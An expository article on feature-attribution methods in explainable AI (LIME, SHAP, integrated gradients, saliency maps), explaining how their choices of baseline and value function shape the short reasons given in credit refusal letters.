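# Feature attribution in explainable AI, and how far it can be summarised into a few reasons for users

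## Attributions, reasons and the steps between them

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, and feature attribution is one of its main families of techniques. A feature is one input that a model uses, such as an applicant's card balance or a pixel in an image. An attribution is the score a method gives a feature for its part in one prediction. Services that have to explain a decision often group these scores, keep the largest and put them into words, so that a credit model with hundreds of features yields a letter with two to four reasons. Such a letter can report the largest scores correctly and still mislead its reader about what the model did.

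Not every model needs feature attribution. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe the traditional credit scorecard, in which each characteristic of an applicant falls into a band, each band has a fixed value, and the score is a weighted sum of those values. A clerk can read off where an applicant lost points. But someone who uses 85% of a card limit gets the same value for it in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent arrears. In a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, the effect of heavy card use can depend on payment history, the age of the file and anything else in the record. Card use then has no single number of points to look up, and with hundreds of features there are far too many combinations to read through. Neural networks are even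 harder to interpret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that their internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which a layperson could hardly use to reason about the model even with full access to it.

A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure computes after the developer has trained the model. It may be global, describing the model's behaviour over many predictions, or local, describing a single prediction. The two can differ, because a feature that hardly matters across a lender's customers may decide the outcome for one customer with an extreme value. Someone who has just been refused a loan wants a local explanation. Some researchers prefer to build models that people can read from the start, because they argue that these models' explanations are more accurate by design.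 Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, respond that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the set of weights that determine how much emphasis a language network gives each word in a text. Researchers treated those weights as a readable account of the network's reasoning until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

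### An invented applicant

In an invented example, a model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default. Its estimate for her is 43%, and its average estimate over all applicants is 10%. That average is the baseline, the input or average prediction that an explanation compares a case with. The attributions divide the gap between the estimate and the baseline among eight features, in units of log-odds. The log-odds of default are the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so 0 means that default and repayment are equally likely, and a negative number means that repayment is more likely.

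| Feature | Attribution (log-odds of default) |
|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | +0.60 |
| Average age of accounts | −0.55 |
| Income against loan size | +0.45 |
| Late payments | +0.40 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.35 |
| Card balance | +0.25 |
| Balance as a share of limit | +0.22 |
| Six-month rise in balance | +0.20 |
| Sum | +1.92 |

Positive numbers raise the estimated risk and negative ones lower it. The baseline of 10% is −2.20 in log-odds. Adding 1.92 gives −0.28, which is 43%.

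Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, prefer log-odds for credit decisions because developers typically fit the models on that scale, but people don't think in log-odds. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, a rise in default risk from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds. The same 0.81 would take the risk from 50% to 69%. The +0.60 for our applicant's oldest account therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. It raises her risk from 10% to about 17% if it is added first, but from 29% to 43% if it is added last, after the other seven features.

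The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of unit, because it can change which feature ranks first. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) who was also using 53% of her revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, the delinquency contributed most to her worse score. They then used the same model to compare her only with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers. Those applicants used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and her revolving credit use became the largest contribution. Both rankings are correct for their comparison groups, but a reader can't tell which comparison was used if a letter gives one leading reason without naming the group.

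### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems. If a letter told our applicant that she was refused mainly because of late payments, most people would believe it, but late payments come third among the features that count against her. A faithful explanation would sound stranger, because one measure of account age counts against her while another counts nearly as heavily in her favour.

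Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers do harm when they conflate these two properties. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also reject judging faithfulness by whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude human judgement from the assessment of faithfulness, because a person who could tell by looking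 whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test explanations with proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test deletes the features named in an explanation and checks whether the model's score drops, while another keeps only those features and checks whether the score holds up. Suppose that a model contains two copies of a delinquency record, either of which is enough for a refusal. An explanation that names one copy does well on the second test but badly on the first, because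 the other copy is still enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to an ambiguity in the explanation. "Late payments" might mean that the refusal depended on them or that they would have been enough to cause it.

In practice, faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg write that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and that for any method there will be inputs on which the explanation and the model diverge. They want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

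### Four steps from model to reader

Between the model and the sentence that a person reads there are usually four steps, and each can lose or distort information.

1. Score the features. A method compresses the model's behaviour around one case into one number per feature. How features act in combination disappears into those numbers, and the numbers depend on the baseline.
2. Group them. Features that belong together form a category. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, card limit and the ratio between them as one block, because changing one of the three alone would produce a record that no applicant could have. Here grouping removes a distortion. It can also create one, since a category's total conceals what goes on inside it, as the two account-age features of the invented applicant will show.
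3. Rank and cut. The service orders the features or categories by size and keeps the top few. A single feature picked out in this way, before any grouping or wording, is a driver. Everything below the line vanishes, and the reader cannot tell whether the survivors account for nearly all of the result or for half of it.
4. Put into words. A driver or a category becomes a reason, the short statement that the user reads. Numbers usually go at this point, and sometimes the direction goes too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote the official interpretation of the US credit rules, under which a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

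Features can also be grouped before they are scored. Shanklin and colleagues examine one such procedure, which Nair and colleagues proposed while at the US bank Wells Fargo for the notices that US lenders must give people they refuse credit. It may combine several measures of credit history into one category, for instance. It then scores each category against an approved reference profile and states those with the largest contributions as the reasons. Because individual features get no scores, nobody can later check whether one feature drove its category's score or two cancelled each other out.

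### What a reason is for

Whether a lost detail matters depends on what the reader wants to do with the reason. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims an explanation may serve for the person a decision affects: to understand why the decision was reached, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a different result next time.

For the invented applicant, different features matter for each of these aims. A description of what the model did has to begin with the age of her oldest account, which has the largest attribution. This is nearly useless as advice, since she can only wait. If she wants to contest the decision, she needs to know which entries in her file counted and what values the lender held for them, because the late payments might belong to someone else with a similar name. Such an error is worth finding even if its attribution is modest, provided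 that correcting it would bring her under the lender's cutoff. If she wants to know what to change, the useful features are those she can change within a few months, such as her card balance, which ranks only sixth by size in the table.

Even then, the table is a poor guide to action. Her +0.25 for card balance compares her with the baseline and doesn't predict what would happen if she paid off a particular sum. Paying down the card would also change her balance as a share of the limit and her six-month rise in balance, and asking for a smaller loan would improve her income relative to loan size even if her income stayed the same. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a man who learns from an explanation that he should raise his income. He takes a better-paid job, but this resets his length of employment, another feature in the same model, and he may fall short again.

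A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the outcome. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a person with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Barocas and colleagues contrast this with the "principal reasons" of US credit law. The official interpretation suggests finding those reasons by identifying the factors on which an applicant falls furthest below an average, and these shortfalls may be too large to fix soon. Counterfactuals tend to identify factors where a small change would have been enough. An applicant who is told only about those factors gets practical advice but may never learn that something else in her record counted heavily against her.

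Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would serve all three aims, but whether they help people contest decisions is open to doubt. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) go through ways in which an algorithmic decision can go wrong, ask how far counterfactuals help people detect the underlying error, and propose modifications. The loan example suggests the difficulty. Its counterfactual would let an applicant notice that the lender had her income wrong, but it would not lead her to a false late payment, because it never mentions late payments.

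### The case for a few reasons

Barocas and colleagues argue that an explanation covering every feature of a large model would overwhelm its reader. This is one objection to sending people the whole list of attributions to avoid what the four steps can lose. Another comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings is that people almost never expect the complete cause of an event, and instead select one or two causes and treat those as the explanation. He cites a story of a fatal car crash, only a few paragraphs long, whose causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People mention only a handful of these, although all of them bear on the accident.

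Extra detail can distort people's judgement. In an experiment that Miller describes, people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both cases, as if people were giving less weight to the hours studied. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the facts had been chosen at random. People evidently assume that an explainer has a reason for including each fact, and a list of two hundred small attributions would encourage them to assume the same about each one.

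This supports short explanations, but it gives much weaker support to the usual way of shortening them, which is to keep the largest scores. Miller calls human selection of causes biased. People prefer causes that are abnormal or intentional, or that separate what happened from what they expected, rather than selecting by size of contribution. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they cite the faulty seals and ignore the oxygen in the air, though the explosion needed both. A baseline can reproduce part of this preference. If Challenger is compared with other launches, oxygen receives no attribution because every launch has it. But an applicant refused a loan probably wants to know why she was refused when others were approved, and a baseline averaged over all applicants doesn't make that comparison. Miller therefore regards attributing causes as only one part of explaining,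 and often the easiest.

He also reports contrary evidence from Kulesza and colleagues, who gave users of a music recommender explanations that varied in soundness (whether what they stated was correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the underlying causes), then measured how well the users understood the system. Explanations with both properties worked best, but took more effort. Completeness helped understanding more than soundness did, and users liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often. A loan refusal letter that gives four true reasons drawn from several hundred features is also sound but incomplete. Song recommendations matter much less to people than loan refusals, and Kulesza and colleagues themselves advise designers not to overwhelm people, but the result is some evidence against the idea that a short list serves readers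 as well as a more complete one.

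## Methods that change the inputs and watch the output

The best-known attribution methods change some of a model's inputs, run the model again and record how the prediction changes. Most of them work on any kind of model because they don't need to look inside it. Their results depend on which altered cases the method tries and what values it fills in for a feature it treats as unknown. The reader of a refusal letter never sees these choices, but either one can change which feature ranks highest.

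### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave almost like a weighted sum near one case. LIME fits such a sum as a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near that case.

LIME first divides the case into parts that a person can recognise. In a text, each part is a word, which is either present or absent. In a photograph, each part is a patch of similar pixels, which is either left as it is or greyed out. LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by switching off random parts, runs the model on each copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It fits a linear model to the weighted results and uses the coefficients as the attributions. A positive coefficient means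 that the part raises the prediction near this case.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation ξ of a case x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

f is the model, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near the case. It is the sum, over all altered copies z, of the squared difference between the model's prediction and the surrogate's, weighted by πₓ(z). The weight is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the case, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is a complexity penalty, which is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. Solving this exactly is impractical, so LIME first picks K features with Lasso, a regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then fits those K by least squares.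 A service that uses LIME this way cuts the list before it computes the final scores, so nobody can later check how close the discarded features came to being included.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out test posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned about message headers rather than religion. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

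Loan data consist mostly of numbers, which LIME's software handles differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed its default settings in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data, and the explanation refers to a bin, such as card use between 40% and 65% of the limit. To make an altered copy, the software picks a random bin for each feature separately, then draws a value from that bin. A copy's weight depends only on how many features have left their original bin. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, at the default width, a copy that differs from the applicant in every feature still has roughly half the weight of one that matches her in all of them, so the neighbourhood isn't very local. Because the software draws each feature separately, some copies are impossible, such as an applicant whose oldest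 account is younger than the average age of her accounts.

Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature the model doesn't use gets zero, apart from sampling noise. For decision trees, however, they found artefacts that can mislead, which is a concern for gradient-boosted credit models.

The width can even change the sign of an attribution. Suppose default risk falls with income overall but rises slightly among people who earn about as much as the invented applicant. A narrow width captures the local rise and gives income a positive coefficient, while a wide one captures the overall fall and gives it a negative coefficient. At some width in between, the coefficient is zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that an unlucky choice of width can remove a feature from the explanation even though it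 may matter a great deal to the prediction. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) explained the same prediction of a random forest on wine data at three widths and found that the explanation changed drastically. At a width of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero, probably because almost every altered copy had a weight near zero, which left the surrogate little to fit.

LIME's explanations also depend on the random seed, which determines the altered copies. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on the same case, each time with 1,000 new copies and a list of five features. Only three features made the list consistently, and their order varied. Ribeiro and colleagues had called their method "fairly robust to sampling noise". Zhou and colleagues trace the instability partly to Lasso, which adds features one at a time,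 choosing the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. When two features are nearly tied, a new batch of copies can change which is chosen first, and that affects all later choices. For images, *SAM* (2020) reports that LIME's heat maps also often change with the seed and with the number of copies.

Zhou and colleagues test at each step whether the leading feature would probably rank first again with fresh copies, and draw more copies if not. They need an upper limit on the number of copies because the test would never separate two equally important features. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, which supports the general approach. More computing time can therefore remove most of the variation caused by the seed. Drawing more copies can't show which width is right, because different widths describe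 the model's behaviour over different neighbourhoods.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Other researchers had already applied them to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a framework that also covers LIME and several other methods. The features are the players, and the prediction is what they divide. A value function v(S) states what the model would be expected to predict for someone who knows only the features in the set S. With M features in all, the attribution of feature i is

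φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the features already known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is thus a feature's average effect over every order in which one could reveal the features.

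In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of default from two features, card balance and late payments. The predicted risk is 10% with neither feature known, 20% with only the card balance known, 14% with only the late payments known and 40% with both known.

| Order of revealing | Card balance adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Card balance, then late payments | 10 points | 20 points |
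| Late payments, then card balance | 26 points | 4 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 18 points | 12 points |

The two attributions add up to the 30 points between the baseline and the prediction, but a reader can't tell from them that more than half of those points come from the combination of the two features. Card balance alone adds 10 points and late payments alone add 4. The other 16 appear only when both are known, and the Shapley value gives each feature half of them. Late payments therefore get an attribution of 12 points, although removing them from the full calculation would lower the prediction by 20.

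The case for Shapley values rests on four axioms. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference to every set of other features must get the same score (symmetry). A feature that never makes a difference must get zero (dummy). If a prediction is the sum of two models' predictions, its attributions must be the sums of the two models' attributions (linearity). Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee make an equivalent argument using a property called consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual weights can violate consistency, and its scores need not add up to the prediction.

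### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula needs a value for every subset of the features, and M features have 2^M subsets. The invented applicant's eight features have 256 subsets, but for 300 features the number of subsets has 91 digits.

KernelSHAP works on any model. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and gives each subset of s features out of M the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine then has 70 times the weight of a subset of five, whereas LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original case. The full regression takes on the order of 2^M + M³ steps, so when there are many features the software has to sample subsets, which brings back some of LIME's random variation. The software also has to run the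 model many times for each subset to average over the features outside it.

TreeSHAP, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), avoids the exponential running time for models made of decision trees. It goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all subsets that would end up in each leaf, so it doesn't have to list the subsets. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five, this is about 400,000 steps, however many features the model has. For linear models with independent features, the attribution is simply the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

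### What to assume about an unknown feature

A trained model normally needs a value for every input, so to leave one out, a method has to average the prediction over possible values. The value function determines which values it uses. Marginal averaging (sometimes called "interventional") draws values for the unknown features from the whole data set, regardless of what is known about the case. Conditional averaging (or "observational") draws them only from cases that agree with the known features. The two give the same result if the features are independent, but features in credit data rarely are.

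Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the simplest example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In credit terms, two bureaus send a lender the same default flag, and half of all applicants have it. The model predicts 1 for an applicant with a flag from bureau A and 0 otherwise, ignoring the flag from bureau B. An applicant with both flags gets a prediction of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two flags. Under marginal averaging, knowing B's flag doesn't change the expected prediction, because the calculation still draws A's flag at random. A's flag therefore gets the whole 0.5 and B's gets zero. Under conditional averaging, B's flag implies A's, so knowing either one raises the expected prediction to 1. Each flag gets 0.25, although the model uses only A's.

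SHAP was ambiguous on this point. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP approximated them by treating the features as independent, which amounts to marginal averaging. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place, because an attribution should reflect what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a value, and setting one input of a computer program doesn't change the others. They worried that other researchers would try to improve SHAP by computing the conditional averages more accurately. They also note that the software's tree explainer had meanwhile changed to fit their view.

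Conditional averaging has a practical weakness too, because few records match an applicant on many features at once. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that it is highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive attributions. But marginal averaging has to run the model on combinations of features that don't occur, such as an applicant with a flag from only one bureau. The training data contains no such applicants, but the model's predictions for them still affect the attribution scores.

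Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither choice is right in general. Marginal averages are true to the model because they credit only features that it uses, while conditional averages are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, conditional averaging gave it credit, although the model had no access to it. Such credit would be a false statement about the model in a refusal letter, but it could help someone checking for discrimination, since a model without a sensitive feature may still rely on others that stand in for it.

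One experiment compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages one after another, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The marginal ranking produced a much larger fall. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds. In such a model, a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was bound to do well on this test. The result does confirm that conditional scores can lead applicants to change features that have little effect on the model's prediction.

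Their other experiment favoured conditional averages. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model on the result. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did, because the model had often used one gene from a correlated group and ignored the rest. A biologist wants to find the relevant genes, whichever of them the model used. A refused loan applicant needs to know what the model used, because it decided her case, and Chen and colleagues recommend marginal averages for explaining loan decisions.

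### The critique by Kumar and colleagues

Chen and colleagues were partly replying to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which calls the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. Kumar and colleagues accept the complaint that marginal averages depend on unrealistic inputs, and add that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves well on the artificial ones. They think conditional averages depend too much on which features one decides to count.

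The example with 18 and 12 points illustrates the second problem. Suppose the lender's data contain an exact copy of the late-payments feature. Under conditional averaging, the copy adds no information, and the predictions for real applicants stay the same. But Kumar and colleagues' formulas now give card balance 20.7 points and each copy of late payments 4.7. The two copies together get 9.3 points, down from 12, and a list of the largest single features would show late payments at only 4.7. Credit data contain many near-copies, so a ranking may depend on how many versions of the same information a developer included.

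Other objections apply to any choice of value function. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, all of them get the same attribution regardless of their values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues trace this to the linearity axiom, which suits additive models but has little intuitive justification for others. They also show that an attribution can mislead someone who treats it as advice. Their example model gives a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages zero across the population. A person with x = 1 scores 2, well above the average, and the attribution for x is positive. She might conclude that raising x further will raise her score, but x = 1 already gives the maximum.

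Chen and colleagues reply that having two value functions is not a flaw, provided the user picks the one that suits the purpose. This resolves the catch-22 fairly well, but not the problems with the product and the curved score, which come from compressing a model's behaviour into one number per feature. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead uses knowledge of what causes what. A feature that influences another can get credit for its indirect effect as well as its direct one. If two features merely share a common cause, the result is the same as with marginal averages. This method is more informative when the causal structure is known, but lenders seldom know how all their features affect one another. Kumar and colleagues had already objected to an earlier causal proposal because its results were so sensitive to the causal knowledge it assumed.

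The dispute has continued in later work. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, so computing the values more accurately would not correct the ranking. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of value function controversial.

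### Faster estimates, and what people use

In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) identify at least 24 distinct algorithms for Shapley attributions and sort them by how each removes features and keeps the computation manageable. Conditional averages are harder to estimate because each subset of known features needs its own estimate of what those features imply about the rest.

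Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tackle this with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. One can estimate a conditional average by fitting a regression that predicts the model's output from the known features alone, but this normally means training a new regression for every subset of features. TabPFN takes the data as part of its input, so it needs no retraining. In a simulation with eight features, Olsen and Christensen knew the true distribution, so they could calculate the true Shapley values. Methods that assumed a bell-shaped distribution did best there because the assumption was correct, but they did notably worse on data of another shape. Over all the tests, TabPFN was usually the most accurate method, and where it wasn't, it was nearly as accurate and took a fraction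 of the time. The calculations still covered all 2^M subsets of M features, so Olsen and Christensen used only data sets with few features. A credit model with hundreds of features would require combining the method with sampling.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) uses additive models, which sum separate functions of the features, to obtain Shapley values quickly. It uses conditional averages, on the grounds that marginal ones give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistical structure of the data. Olsen and Christensen call conditional averages the standard in the field, which is hard to reconcile with the arguments of Janzing and colleagues and with what much of the software computes.

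*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes SHAP as the standard tool for everyday work with tabular data, and attributes much of its influence to the fast algorithms for trees. But two lenders that both report using SHAP may have used different value functions and baselines, and their attributions would then measure different things.

### Global rankings

Developers often want to know which features matter to a model overall. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Like marginal averaging, it creates combinations that don't occur in the data, and Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that this can make its results highly misleading. Mean absolute SHAP averages the size of a feature's attributions across the records, ignoring their sign. Kim and colleagues point out that the resulting rank therefore doesn't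 show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. A feature may rank first because both very high and very low values raise the prediction, so no overall statement such as "more of this means more risk" would be true.

Neither measure gives a reason for one person's outcome. Suppose that among 100 applicants, late payments have an attribution of +1.90 for five people and −0.10 for the other 95, while income has +0.30 for half of them and −0.30 for the rest. The mean absolute values are 0.19 for late payments and 0.30 for income, so income ranks higher. But for the five people with bad payment records, late payments count more than six times as much as income. The missing signs can be even more misleading in a letter to an applicant. The average age of accounts might rank near the top for a lender's customers as a whole, but it counted in the invented applicant's favour, so giving it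 as a reason for refusing her would be false.

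## Gradient-based methods and explanations that are not scores

LIME and KernelSHAP run a model many times on altered inputs, which takes a lot of computation for a photograph with 50,000 pixels. Neural networks allow a faster approach. Developers train them with backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and calculates how much each part affects the output. Backpropagation can also calculate, in a single pass, how steeply the output rises or falls with each input. These slopes make up the gradient. The output of gradient-boosted trees changes in steps and is flat in between, which leaves them with no useful gradient, so people mostly use gradient-based methods on networks that process images or text.

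### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a picture called a saliency map. They calculated the slope of a network's score for one class, such as "dog", with respect to the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The steepest of the three slopes, ignoring sign, sets the pixel's brightness on the map. The justification resembles LIME's. Very close to the original image, the score behaves like a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the gradient supplies the weights.

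They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a recognition contest, although their network had learned only from labels for whole images. All five of their guesses were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose method wasn't limited to such labels. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are. But a network may recognise a boat by the water around it, and a faithful map would then highlight the water.

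The gradient fails as an attribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If x is an applicant's number of late payments and f is a credit risk score, the first late payment raises the score to its maximum. For an applicant with two late payments, the slope is zero, so the gradient gives late payments no attribution, although they are the only reason her score is 1 rather than 0.

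This is common in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) follows a network's output as a black image gradually turns into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes. Removing one input at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network with two inputs, either of which is enough for the full output. When both are present, removing either one doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero for both.

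### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes on the way from a baseline to the actual input. For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position on the straight line between the two. In the late-payments example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise.

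As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral. A developer can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual difference in output, but a correct sum doesn't show that the method has divided the difference well among the features.

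Integrated gradients can divide an output among the inputs differently from the Shapley value. Suppose a lender sets a credit limit at the smaller of two amounts, £1,000 based on income and £3,000 based on collateral, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole £1,000 to income, while the Shapley value attributes £500 to each input. A letter explaining the limit would therefore give one reason under integrated gradients and two under the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function in their comparison, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues object to attributing everything to the smaller input, because this obscures the relevance of the other. But for an applicant who wants a higher limit, attributing it all to income is more useful, because extra collateral would not raise the limit.

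Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients partly by claiming that it was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to this claim, and it establishes uniqueness using four different sets of axioms. None of these axioms determines which baseline to use.

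For images, the usual baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a photograph of a killer whale to show that black pixels then get no attribution, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even though black covers much of the animal. With a baseline of any other single colour, the parts of the object in that colour get no attribution. The same problem arises with tabular data. If a patient's blood sugar and its baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, a loan applicant would also be compared with someone who has no income and no late payments, so her lack of late payments could never count in her favour.

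Other baselines have other weaknesses. The image whose colours are as far as possible from the original's still contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy removes information intuitively, but the attributions then favour fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. Random noise matches some pixels by chance. Averaging the attributions over many random baselines can correct this, but the developer then has to choose a distribution of baselines. For credit data, past applicants would be a natural choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal, and mention that black may give cleaner pictures than noise. Cleaner pictures may make an explanation look more plausible, but they don't show that black represents missing information correctly.

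### SmoothGrad, relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

Raw saliency maps are full of speckles. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that gradients can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and averages their saliency maps. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. They concede that the speckles might appear because the network relies on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would make the map more plausible but less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) criticises SmoothGrad because some of the noisy copies contain values outside the permitted range, which adds further noise to the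 average.

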